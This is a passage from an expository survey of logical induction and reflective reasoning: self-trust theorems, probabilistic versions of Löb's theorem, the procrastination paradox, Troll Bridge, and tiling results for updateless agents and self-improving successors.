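This resembles the outer reflection principle, with near-certainty in place of certainty. The theorem guarantees nothing when the price is within δₙ of a bound, and its guarantee is too weak to be useful on days when εₙ is still large. But it applies to a reasoner that can be run as a program, and anyone who runs it can prove in PA what the price was.

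For any rational p between 0 and 1, let χₙ be a paradoxical sentence equivalent to "Pₙ('χₙ') < p". By the paradox-resistance theorem, Pₙ(χₙ) tends to p as n grows. If the price were clearly below p on infinitely many days, a trader could buy shares on those days and receive $1 for each. If it were clearly above p on infinitely many days, a trader could sell shares that turn out to be worthless.

For p = 0.8, the price gets so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can profit by guessing which side it is on. The fraction of these sentences that are true also comes arbitrarily close to 80% infinitely often.

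*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives a human version. A friend with a very precise brain scanner asks someone how likely they think the claim "At 10am tomorrow, you will assign this claim a probability below 80%" is to be true. If they are confident either way at that time, they will be wrong. Their probability is therefore pushed towards 80%, where they cannot tell whether the scanner will find it below the threshold.

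χₙ refers to its own price on day n. Once that price is published, a calculation shows whether it was below p, and the price of χₙ eventually moves to $0 or $1. The paradox therefore affects only the prices up to day n, whereas the sentence W in the 2013 theorem keeps its probability of 0.3 permanently.

### Trust in later beliefs

A reasoner who expects to be more confident in φ tomorrow should be more confident today. The theorem called "no expected net update" establishes this for the inductor:

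Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ(P_f(n)(φₙ)).

Here f(n) is a later day, possibly much later, and Eₙ is the expected value according to the prices on day n. The difference between the two sides tends to zero. If the inductor could predict that a price would rise, a trader could buy now and sell later.

This is weaker than trust. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner that gives φ a probability of 0.5 and is certain that its later self will work out whether φ is true, then assign probability 0 if φ is true and 1 if φ is false. The expected later probability is 0.5, as the theorem requires, yet the reasoner does not trust its later self.

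The property one would want is roughly

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p,

where "≳" means "at least, apart from an error that tends to zero". On learning that it will later give φ a probability above 95%, the reasoner should already give φ at least about 95%. It is a probabilistic counterpart of the implication in Löb's theorem, "if PA proves φ, then φ".

Taken literally, the formula is false, and a good reasoner should not satisfy it. Let φ be equivalent to "P_later('φ') < 0.5". If the reasoner learns that the later probability is above 0.5, it can conclude that φ is false, so its conditional probability for φ should be about 0. It can do better than its later self because it knows the later probability more precisely than the later self could.

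The exact theorem blurs the threshold. It uses a weight, Ind, that is 0 when the later probability is at most p, rises in a straight line, and reaches 1 when the later probability is p + δ. The margin δ can shrink from day to day but must stay positive. Let 1(φ) be 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. The self-trust theorem is

Eₙ(1(φ) × Ind) ≳ p × Eₙ(Ind).

When Eₙ(Ind) is not close to zero, dividing both sides by it gives the rough formula again, with a soft condition instead of the sharp one.

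For the sentence above with p = 0.5, the weight is positive only when the later probability exceeds 0.5. φ is then false, so the left side is 0, and the theorem requires Eₙ(Ind) to be close to 0 too. This is reasonable because the later probability will be so near 0.5 that it barely enters the blurred zone.

With a sharp threshold at 0.5, the right side would instead be about 0.25, and the inequality would fail, because the inductor assigns about equal probability to the later price reaching 0.5 and falling short. If p = 0.49 and δ is small enough, a later price near 0.5 gets the full weight of 1. The inductor gives φ a probability of about 0.5, which is above 0.49 as required.

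### Consistency and halting

Gödel's second theorem stops PA from proving its own consistency, but an inductor that learns from PA's theorems can still become confident that no contradiction will be found. If PA is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's day-n probability that PA has no proof of 0 = 1 with f(n) or fewer symbols tends to 1. Each of these statements is a theorem of PA, because a finite search confirms it, so the inductor can learn the pattern long before anyone could finish the searches. It can learn to expect the same of stronger theories, provided they are consistent.

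A program that presumed every theory consistent until it found a contradiction would do equally well on this test. But the inductor also recognises inconsistent theories early. If a program can efficiently list theories that are all inconsistent, the inductor's day-n probability that the nth theory is inconsistent tends to 1, even if the shortest contradiction is far too long to find by day n.

The general statement that PA is consistent behaves differently, because PA neither proves nor refutes it, and the limiting probability of any such sentence lies strictly between 0 and 1. The probability cannot fall to 0, because a trader starting with $1 could then exploit the prices. The trader spends 50 cents on one share when the price drops below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it drops below 25, and so on. If the price tended to 0, the trader would buy an unlimited number of shares for a total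 of $1. At every stage, the sentence would be true in some plausible world, since PA never refutes it, so the trader's net worth in such worlds would have no upper bound. Similarly, the probability cannot rise to 1, because a trader could exploit that by selling shares as the price approached $1.

So the inductor never becomes certain that PA is consistent, and the criterion doesn't even require the limiting probability to be high. The theorem prover never supplies evidence against the nonstandard models in which Con(PA) is false.

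Turing's halting problem, deciding whether a given program ever stops, leads to the same division. Given an efficient list of programs that all halt, the inductor learns to predict that they halt, however long they run. Given an efficient list of programs that provably never halt, it learns to predict that they don't. The difficult programs are those that run forever although PA cannot prove it. For a list of these, the inductor's day-n probability that the nth program halts within f(n) steps tends to 0 for every computable f, but its limiting probability that such a program ever halts stays above 0. This seems close to how a careful programmer would treat a program that has run for years. It does not contradict Turing, who ruled out a method that always gives the right answer.

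### Certainty about general statements

An inductor that has seen a property hold for more and more numbers does not always approach certainty that it holds for all of them. The consistency of PA is an example. Generalizing in this way would be desirable, but Garrabrant and colleagues report a 2013 result by Will Sawin and Abram Demski that no computable process can approach a set of beliefs that generalizes this way, is at least weakly coherent, and avoids extreme probabilities for sentences that are neither provable nor refutable.

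The undefinability theorem of Mercier and colleagues helps explain the conflict for a logical inductor. A formula of arithmetic can define the inductor's limiting probabilities, because "this program's outputs settle to r" is a statement about numbers. These probabilities already give every simple calculation the right value. If they also satisfied the Gaifman condition, this would extend to statements about all numbers, then to statements with two alternating quantifiers ("for every x there is a y"), and so on. They would then assign probability 1 to exactly the truths of arithmetic, which no definable distribution can do.

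Mercier and colleagues also show that the Gaifman condition follows if every model has the same domain, such as the standard natural numbers. An inductor must therefore give some probability to models with extra elements.

### Speed

Every guarantee above concerns what happens eventually. If all of an inductor's prices were set to zero on day 23, it would still satisfy the criterion, because changing prices on finitely many days never affects whether the criterion is met.

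There is also no general way to compute how long to wait. Suppose a program could calculate, for any theorem and any margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. We could then find out whether PA proves a sentence φ by searching for a proof while also checking whether φ's price ever falls outside one of these margins after the day calculated for it. If PA proves φ, the first search succeeds. If it doesn't, φ's limiting price is below $1, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide which sentences PA proves.

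The algorithm is also impractically slow, since MarketMaker searches through lists of prices by brute force while TradingFirm simulates an ever larger collection of traders. Restricting the traders to linear time would allow a faster inductor, but it would learn fewer patterns. The algorithm also can't focus on a chosen question, so someone who wanted its probability for one digit of π would have to wait while it priced other sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues present it as a theoretical ideal, comparable to Ray Solomonoff's method for predicting sequences of observations, which no program can compute but which resembles practical methods that combine many predictors. They left open whether a small market of simple traders, with approximate prices, would learn logical patterns well in practice.

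## Can such an agent trust its later self or a successor?

Garrabrant and colleagues' self-trust theorem shows that if a logical inductor learns it will later find a sentence likely, it finds that sentence about as likely now. Before an agent lets a later version of itself act, it also has to judge what that version will do with its beliefs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff posed this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, using agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, so that one design repeats like a tile. Their agents relied on proof and ran into the Löbian obstacle.

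### Löb's theorem with probabilities

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong went through Löb's derivation with "φ has probability at least 1 − a" in place of "φ is provable", to see where it would break. A probabilistic Löb's theorem would state that, for any a below 1, a system that proves "if P('Q') ≥ 1 − a, then Q" also proves Q. The derivation uses three rules, which the system must be able to apply to itself:

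- If it proves A, it proves that A's probability is as close to 1 as one likes.
- If A has probability at least 1 − a, the system is nearly certain that A's probability is at least 1 − a − b. Here b can be any positive number, but not 0.
- If "A implies B" has probability at least 1 − a and A has probability at least 1 − b, then B has probability at least 1 − a − b.

Suppose the system proves "if P('Q') ≥ 0.9, then Q". As in the original derivation, the diagonal lemma supplies a sentence L, this time with

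L ↔ (if P('L') ≥ 0.95, then Q).

1. Imagine that P('L') is at least 0.96. The right-hand side, "if P('L') ≥ 0.95, then Q", then has a probability of at least about 0.96 too.
2. By the second rule, the system is nearly certain that P('L') ≥ 0.95.
3. By the third rule, Q has a probability of at least about 0.96, minus some small errors. That is above 0.9, so Q holds.
4. The system has now proved "if P('L') ≥ 0.96, then Q".

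Löb's derivation would next conclude L, but L contains 0.95 and step 4 contains 0.96. Starting from 0.951 or 0.9501 narrows the gap, but the second rule always leaves a small difference. With exact self-knowledge (b = 0), there would be no gap, and the system would prove L, then that L is very probable, and then Q.

So far this shows only that one proof fails, but Armstrong also gave a counterexample to the theorem itself. It applies to any consistent system that follows the first rule and proves P('φ') + P('¬φ') = 1. Let F be a contradiction. The system proves ¬F, so it proves P('¬F') ≥ 0.9 and therefore P('F') ≤ 0.1, which refutes "P('F') ≥ 0.5". Because the system refutes this condition, it proves "if P('F') ≥ 0.5, then F". The probabilistic Löb's theorem would then require it to prove F, but a consistent system cannot prove a contradiction.

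PA cannot use this argument, because proving that F has no proof would amount to proving PA's own consistency. The probabilistic system has a comparable guarantee. It is given that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation sum to 1, which implies that it never assigns high probability to both. The counterexample therefore assumes that the system starts with considerable information about its own probabilities.

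The failure of Löb's theorem is also far from enough for trust. The system can prove the implication about F only because it can already prove that F is improbable. A parent agent needs to prove similar implications for sentences like "this action is safe", whose truth it does not know.

### Believing in one's own coherence

An agent that builds a successor with its own design would want to know that agents with this design have accurate beliefs about themselves in general, not just one sentence at a time. The inner reflection principle expresses this as a single sentence of the system's language: for every φ and all rational a and b, if P('φ') lies strictly between a and b, then P assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. Jessica Taylor proved that any coherent distribution satisfying the outer reflection principle must assign probability 0 to the sentence "P is coherent and the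 inner reflection principle holds".

Under the outer principle, the sentence G with G ↔ P('G') < 1 must have probability 1. A positive probability for R contradicts this:

1. Assume R, and suppose that P('G') is below 1. By the inner principle, the statement "P('G') < 1" has probability 1. It is equivalent to G, so by coherence P('G') is 1, which contradicts the supposition.
2. So R implies that P('G') is 1, and therefore that G is false.
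3. If R has positive probability, ¬G has at least that much, so P(G) is below 1, which the outer principle rules out.

Taylor had hoped that R would have a positive probability. Even a one-in-a-million chance would have let the system condition on R, as if it had learned that R was true, and gain more self-knowledge each time it repeated the step. This is impossible if R has probability zero. The difficulty comes from combining the outer and inner principles. Taylor reported, without having written up the proofs, that a distribution can satisfy the outer principle while assigning probability 1 to its own coherence, and that another can do the same with the inner principle if it gives up the outer one.

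One proposed repair loosened the inner principle by a small margin ε. If P('φ') lies between a and b, then P need only assign a probability above 1 − ε to the statement that P('φ') lies between a − ε and b + ε. For any particular φ, a and b, the outer principle already ensures that P assigns probability 1 to this loosened principle. Suppose instead that P gave an exception some positive probability. Then φ's actual probability would have to lie between a and b, endpoints included, and so strictly inside the wider interval. The outer principle would make P assign probability 1 to that fact, and also probability 1 to the statement that P assigns the fact a probability above 1 − ε. The exception would then have probability 0, which contradicts the assumption.

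But the parent needs one sentence that covers every φ, a and b. A rough argument using another liar-like sentence suggests that this is impossible when ε is small, although the argument may rule out only a slightly stronger principle. ε could instead vary with φ, but nobody in that discussion had a rule for choosing ε.

### Putting the task off forever

An agent can also trust its later self too much. Suppose it wants to press a button at some point and does not care when. Each day it can press the button, or leave its code unchanged and face the same choice tomorrow. It reasons that tomorrow it will either press the button or have found a good argument that it will press it later. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it doesn't need to press it today. The same reasoning applies every day, and the agent never presses the button.

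*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) calls this the procrastination paradox and derives it formally for an agent with an axiom that lets it trust the proofs of later versions that use the same theory. An agent that relies on ordinary set theory lacks such an axiom, so it cannot justify waiting and presses the button. The Löbian obstacle thus prevents the paradox, and anyone who removes the obstacle has to prevent the paradox in another way.

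The 2013 distribution does not provide one. Fallenstein and Soares report that an agent using it procrastinates in almost the same way as the proof-based systems. This follows quickly from the outer reflection principle. Suppose the agent presses the button on day n exactly if it assigns a probability below 0.99 to Bₙ, the sentence "I press the button on some day after day n".

1. Suppose P(Bₙ) is below 0.99 for some n. Pressing after day n + 1 is one way of pressing after day n, so P(Bₙ₊₁) is below 0.99 as well.
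2. By the outer principle, the distribution is certain that P('Bₙ₊₁') is below 0.99, and so it is certain that the agent presses on day n + 1.
3. Day n + 1 comes after day n, so P(Bₙ) is 1. This contradicts step 1.

So P(Bₙ) is at least 0.99 on every day, and the agent never acts. If these probabilities all exceed 0.99, the distribution also assigns probability 1, for each ordinary day, to the agent not pressing on that day. The press the agent expects then falls on an "infinite" day, which exists only in nonstandard models.

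*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* reproduces the problem using reflective oracles. Agent i must press the button if the probability that a later agent presses it is below 1, and otherwise may do either. The oracle's only consistent answer is that someone will certainly press, and this answer remains consistent even if nobody does. This happens because "someone presses from i onwards" is defined as "i presses, or someone presses from i + 1 onwards", which never reaches a base case.

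Some readers doubted that that argument matters, since no real agent can pass on a task forever. If there is a last day, the agent on that day has to press the button, and earlier agents can rely on it to do so. A defender can reply that people immediately see why waiting forever fails, even in an infinite setting, so a formal account of reasoning that misses this is incomplete. Fallenstein suggested limiting agents to goals for which sufficiently late actions make little difference. That seems sensible for a button but is harder to accept for the survival of a civilisation, because it would mean that lasting for some finite time is almost as good as lasting indefinitely.

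Fallenstein and Soares describe a partial solution that uses proof and this kind of goal. It relies on an infinite sequence of theories, all of which prove only true statements, in which each theory can trust the next for claims of the form "for every time t, a certain checkable condition holds". An example is "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". An agent can therefore approve successors indefinitely, whereas the sequence from PA₂ down to PA runs out. "I will press the button eventually" does not have the required form, so this limited trust does not justify waiting. Comparisons of total reward do have the form if later rewards count for less and less, because the most an agent could receive after any given time is then known, and finite calculations can check the rest.

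### Troll Bridge

Löb's theorem can sometimes create trust, but this trust can depend on which proof each agent looks for first. In one example, an endless line of agents all use PA, and each can quit, continue or explode. Continuing is best as long as no later agent explodes. If each agent first looks for a proof that continuing leads to the best result, then a proof that they all continue would cause them all to continue. PA proves this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that they all continue. But if the next agent first looks for a proof that would make it explode, it would find one if PA were inconsistent. The current agent cannot prove that PA is consistent, so it quits, even though the next agent would never have exploded.

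In Troll Bridge, a problem that Abram Demski presented using results by Sam Eisenstat, Löb's theorem also leads an agent to reject a safe action. The agent gets 10 points for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for staying put. If it crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent loses 10 points.

The probabilistic version assumes an agent that gives probability 1 to everything PA proves. The agent compares its expected score if it crosses with its expected score if it stays. This comparison makes no sense if either action has probability 0, so the agent also follows the "chicken rule": if it ever gives an action probability 0, it takes that action. The rule also prevents a known failure in which an agent rejects an action only because it has proved that it won't take that action. The troll counts the chicken rule as a bad reason for crossing.

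1. Suppose PA proves "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up".
2. The agent then expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so it would cross only under the chicken rule.
3. In that case the troll does blow up the bridge. So if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up.
4. PA can follow steps 1 to 3, so it proves that if the statement in step 1 is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves the statement, and the agent stays put.

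The agent is certain that crossing leads to the explosion, so it would refuse even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a point and the chance of faulty logic were tiny. One reader thought this was reasonable, at least for the version in which the agent acts only on proof, because crossing would mean that the agent had proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. Demski replied that a chess player who wants to know what a move would lead to should not start by assuming that only a mad player would make it, since the move may look mad only because the player has already ruled it out. This reply is more convincing for the probabilistic agent, which could have crossed safely if it had judged the odds to be in its favour.

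Logical inductors do not start out believing everything PA proves, so step 2 needs a separate argument for them. Demski considered an agent that meets the bridge repeatedly and occasionally acts at random, with a troll that punishes random crossings. He expected an agent using a logical inductor to cross successfully for a long time, then find the Löb-style proof and stop crossing, but he left out the proof for this case.

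*passing troll bridge* finds that whether the agent crosses depends on how much a trader can bet once a proof appears. If the inductor moves a sentence's price to $1 as soon as the theorem prover lists it, the agent probably refuses to cross. The standard algorithm seems able to fail too. Its Budgeter restricts a trader by the losses it could suffer in plausible worlds, but shares in a proved sentence cannot lose money in any of them. A trader can therefore buy as many of these shares as it can name and outweigh all the other traders. So if PA proved that crossing leads to an explosion, the agent would come to believe it and refuse to cross, which is the implication that Löb's theorem needs.

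A modified algorithm uses a trader's wealth to limit how many shares it can trade. A safe crossing is worth 1, staying 0.5 and an explosion 0. One trader starts with a large budget and buys shares in the success of crossing whenever they cost less than 51 cents. This keeps the expected value of crossing above 0.505, so the agent crosses. Traders who bet against crossing tend to lose, because nearly every crossing succeeds. If a proof of an explosion appeared, these traders could not outbid the large trader, and the agent would keep crossing. The agent is therefore no longer guaranteed to believe what has been proved, so the argument in step 2 fails and the proof never appears.

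This solution has drawbacks. Some polynomial-time traders can exploit the new market by increasing their bets very fast, so it is not strictly a logical inductor, although *passing troll bridge* argues that the good properties in the original paper still hold. The argument also assumes that information about past crossings arrives without bias, and it relies on an unproved conjecture that a gambler at a disadvantage is very unlikely to catch up with a much richer opponent. *passing troll bridge* calls the design "horribly hacky", and it is uncomfortable that the agent succeeds because it would disbelieve a valid proof.

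### Tiling theorems for updateless agents

Armstrong's observation led Demski and colleagues to look for a positive result. They say an agent trusts a later decision if it does not prefer to modify that decision when given the chance. A design tiles if the agent, when making earlier decisions, trusts later ones in this sense.

Their theorems concern updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has already seen heads gains nothing by paying, but committing to pay before the toss is worth $45 on average, so a UDT agent pays. Because it already does what it would have committed to, it should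 have little reason to bind its later self.

UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once, with an action for every observation it might make. Its tiling theorem assumes fairness, which means that the expected payoff depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. An environment that punished agents for being written in C++ would be unfair. Any policy that includes self-modification has a counterpart that behaves the same way without it, and under fairness the two have the same expected payoff. So the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

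The proof is short because the agent fixes all its actions in one calculation, so it never faces the harder problem of trusting a later reasoner. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked for results in which the earlier agent cannot predict what the later one will do, a requirement they called the Vingean principle.

UDT 1.0 comes closer, since it chooses one action at a time and may be uncertain about its other choices, but this uncertainty can lead it to a worse outcome. Suppose an agent chooses a green or red button in each of two rounds. It knows which round it is in but doesn't remember its first choice. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks the chance that its other choice is green is below one third, it prefers red and may end up with $5 instead of $10. Such an agent would have a reason to modify itself into UDT 1.1. The second theorem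 therefore assumes coordination, meaning that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent judges each of that policy's actions to be at least as good as the action it would take itself. Given coordination and fairness, UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying too, because the agent's trust in itself depends on assuming that it believes its own decisions are good.

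In a further theorem, the agent has to do more reasoning, but it can only make modifications that force a single action in response to one other observation. Under a fairness assumption, forcing an action is worth exactly as much as learning that the later self will choose it anyway. That is worth no more than the best available combination of a present and a later action. The agent also expects "whatever my later self finds best" to do at least as well as the later action in that combination. Finally, it knows that its later self follows UDT 1.0, and a weaker coordination assumption ensures that this rule picks the same action, so the agent gains nothing by forcing it.

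Here the agent does not need to know which action its later self will choose, but it must know, or overestimate, how good that action will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The proof also uses the agent's expectations about its own expectations. The 2013 framework could handle these without contradiction, but nobody could compute the result. Demski and colleagues call their theorems "mathematical sketches", which is fair, since they assume the agent has much of the self-knowledge that the earlier results show is hard to obtain.

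Demski and colleagues would prefer to build on logical induction, but there are two obstacles. Updateless decision theory (UDT) relies on the agent's earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest prices can be almost anything. A UDT agent also has to consider every state of belief it might later be in, but a sentence that lists all of an inductor's current prices is far longer than any sentence it has priced. Eisenstat has proposed extra rules for such long sentences, and Demski and colleagues conjecture that these rules and some further conditions would lead to a more realistic tiling theorem.

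Papers from 2026 study self-improvement through computability and mainly add limits. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) shows that one machine can simulate a whole chain of self-revisions, so revision never lets a computable agent solve the halting problem, although it may keep producing useful improvements forever. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies agents that verify each modification before accepting it. It constructs self-referential programs for which a better measure of success does not help, and finds that only restrictions help, such as bounded evaluation and a finite set of proposals.

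*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) bears more directly on trust in a line of successors. It constructs two cases with the same language model, starting agent, initial tests and first successor. Later modifications can improve the successor's performance in one case but never change it in the other. Without restrictions on how updates work, no measurement at the first step can distinguish the two cases.
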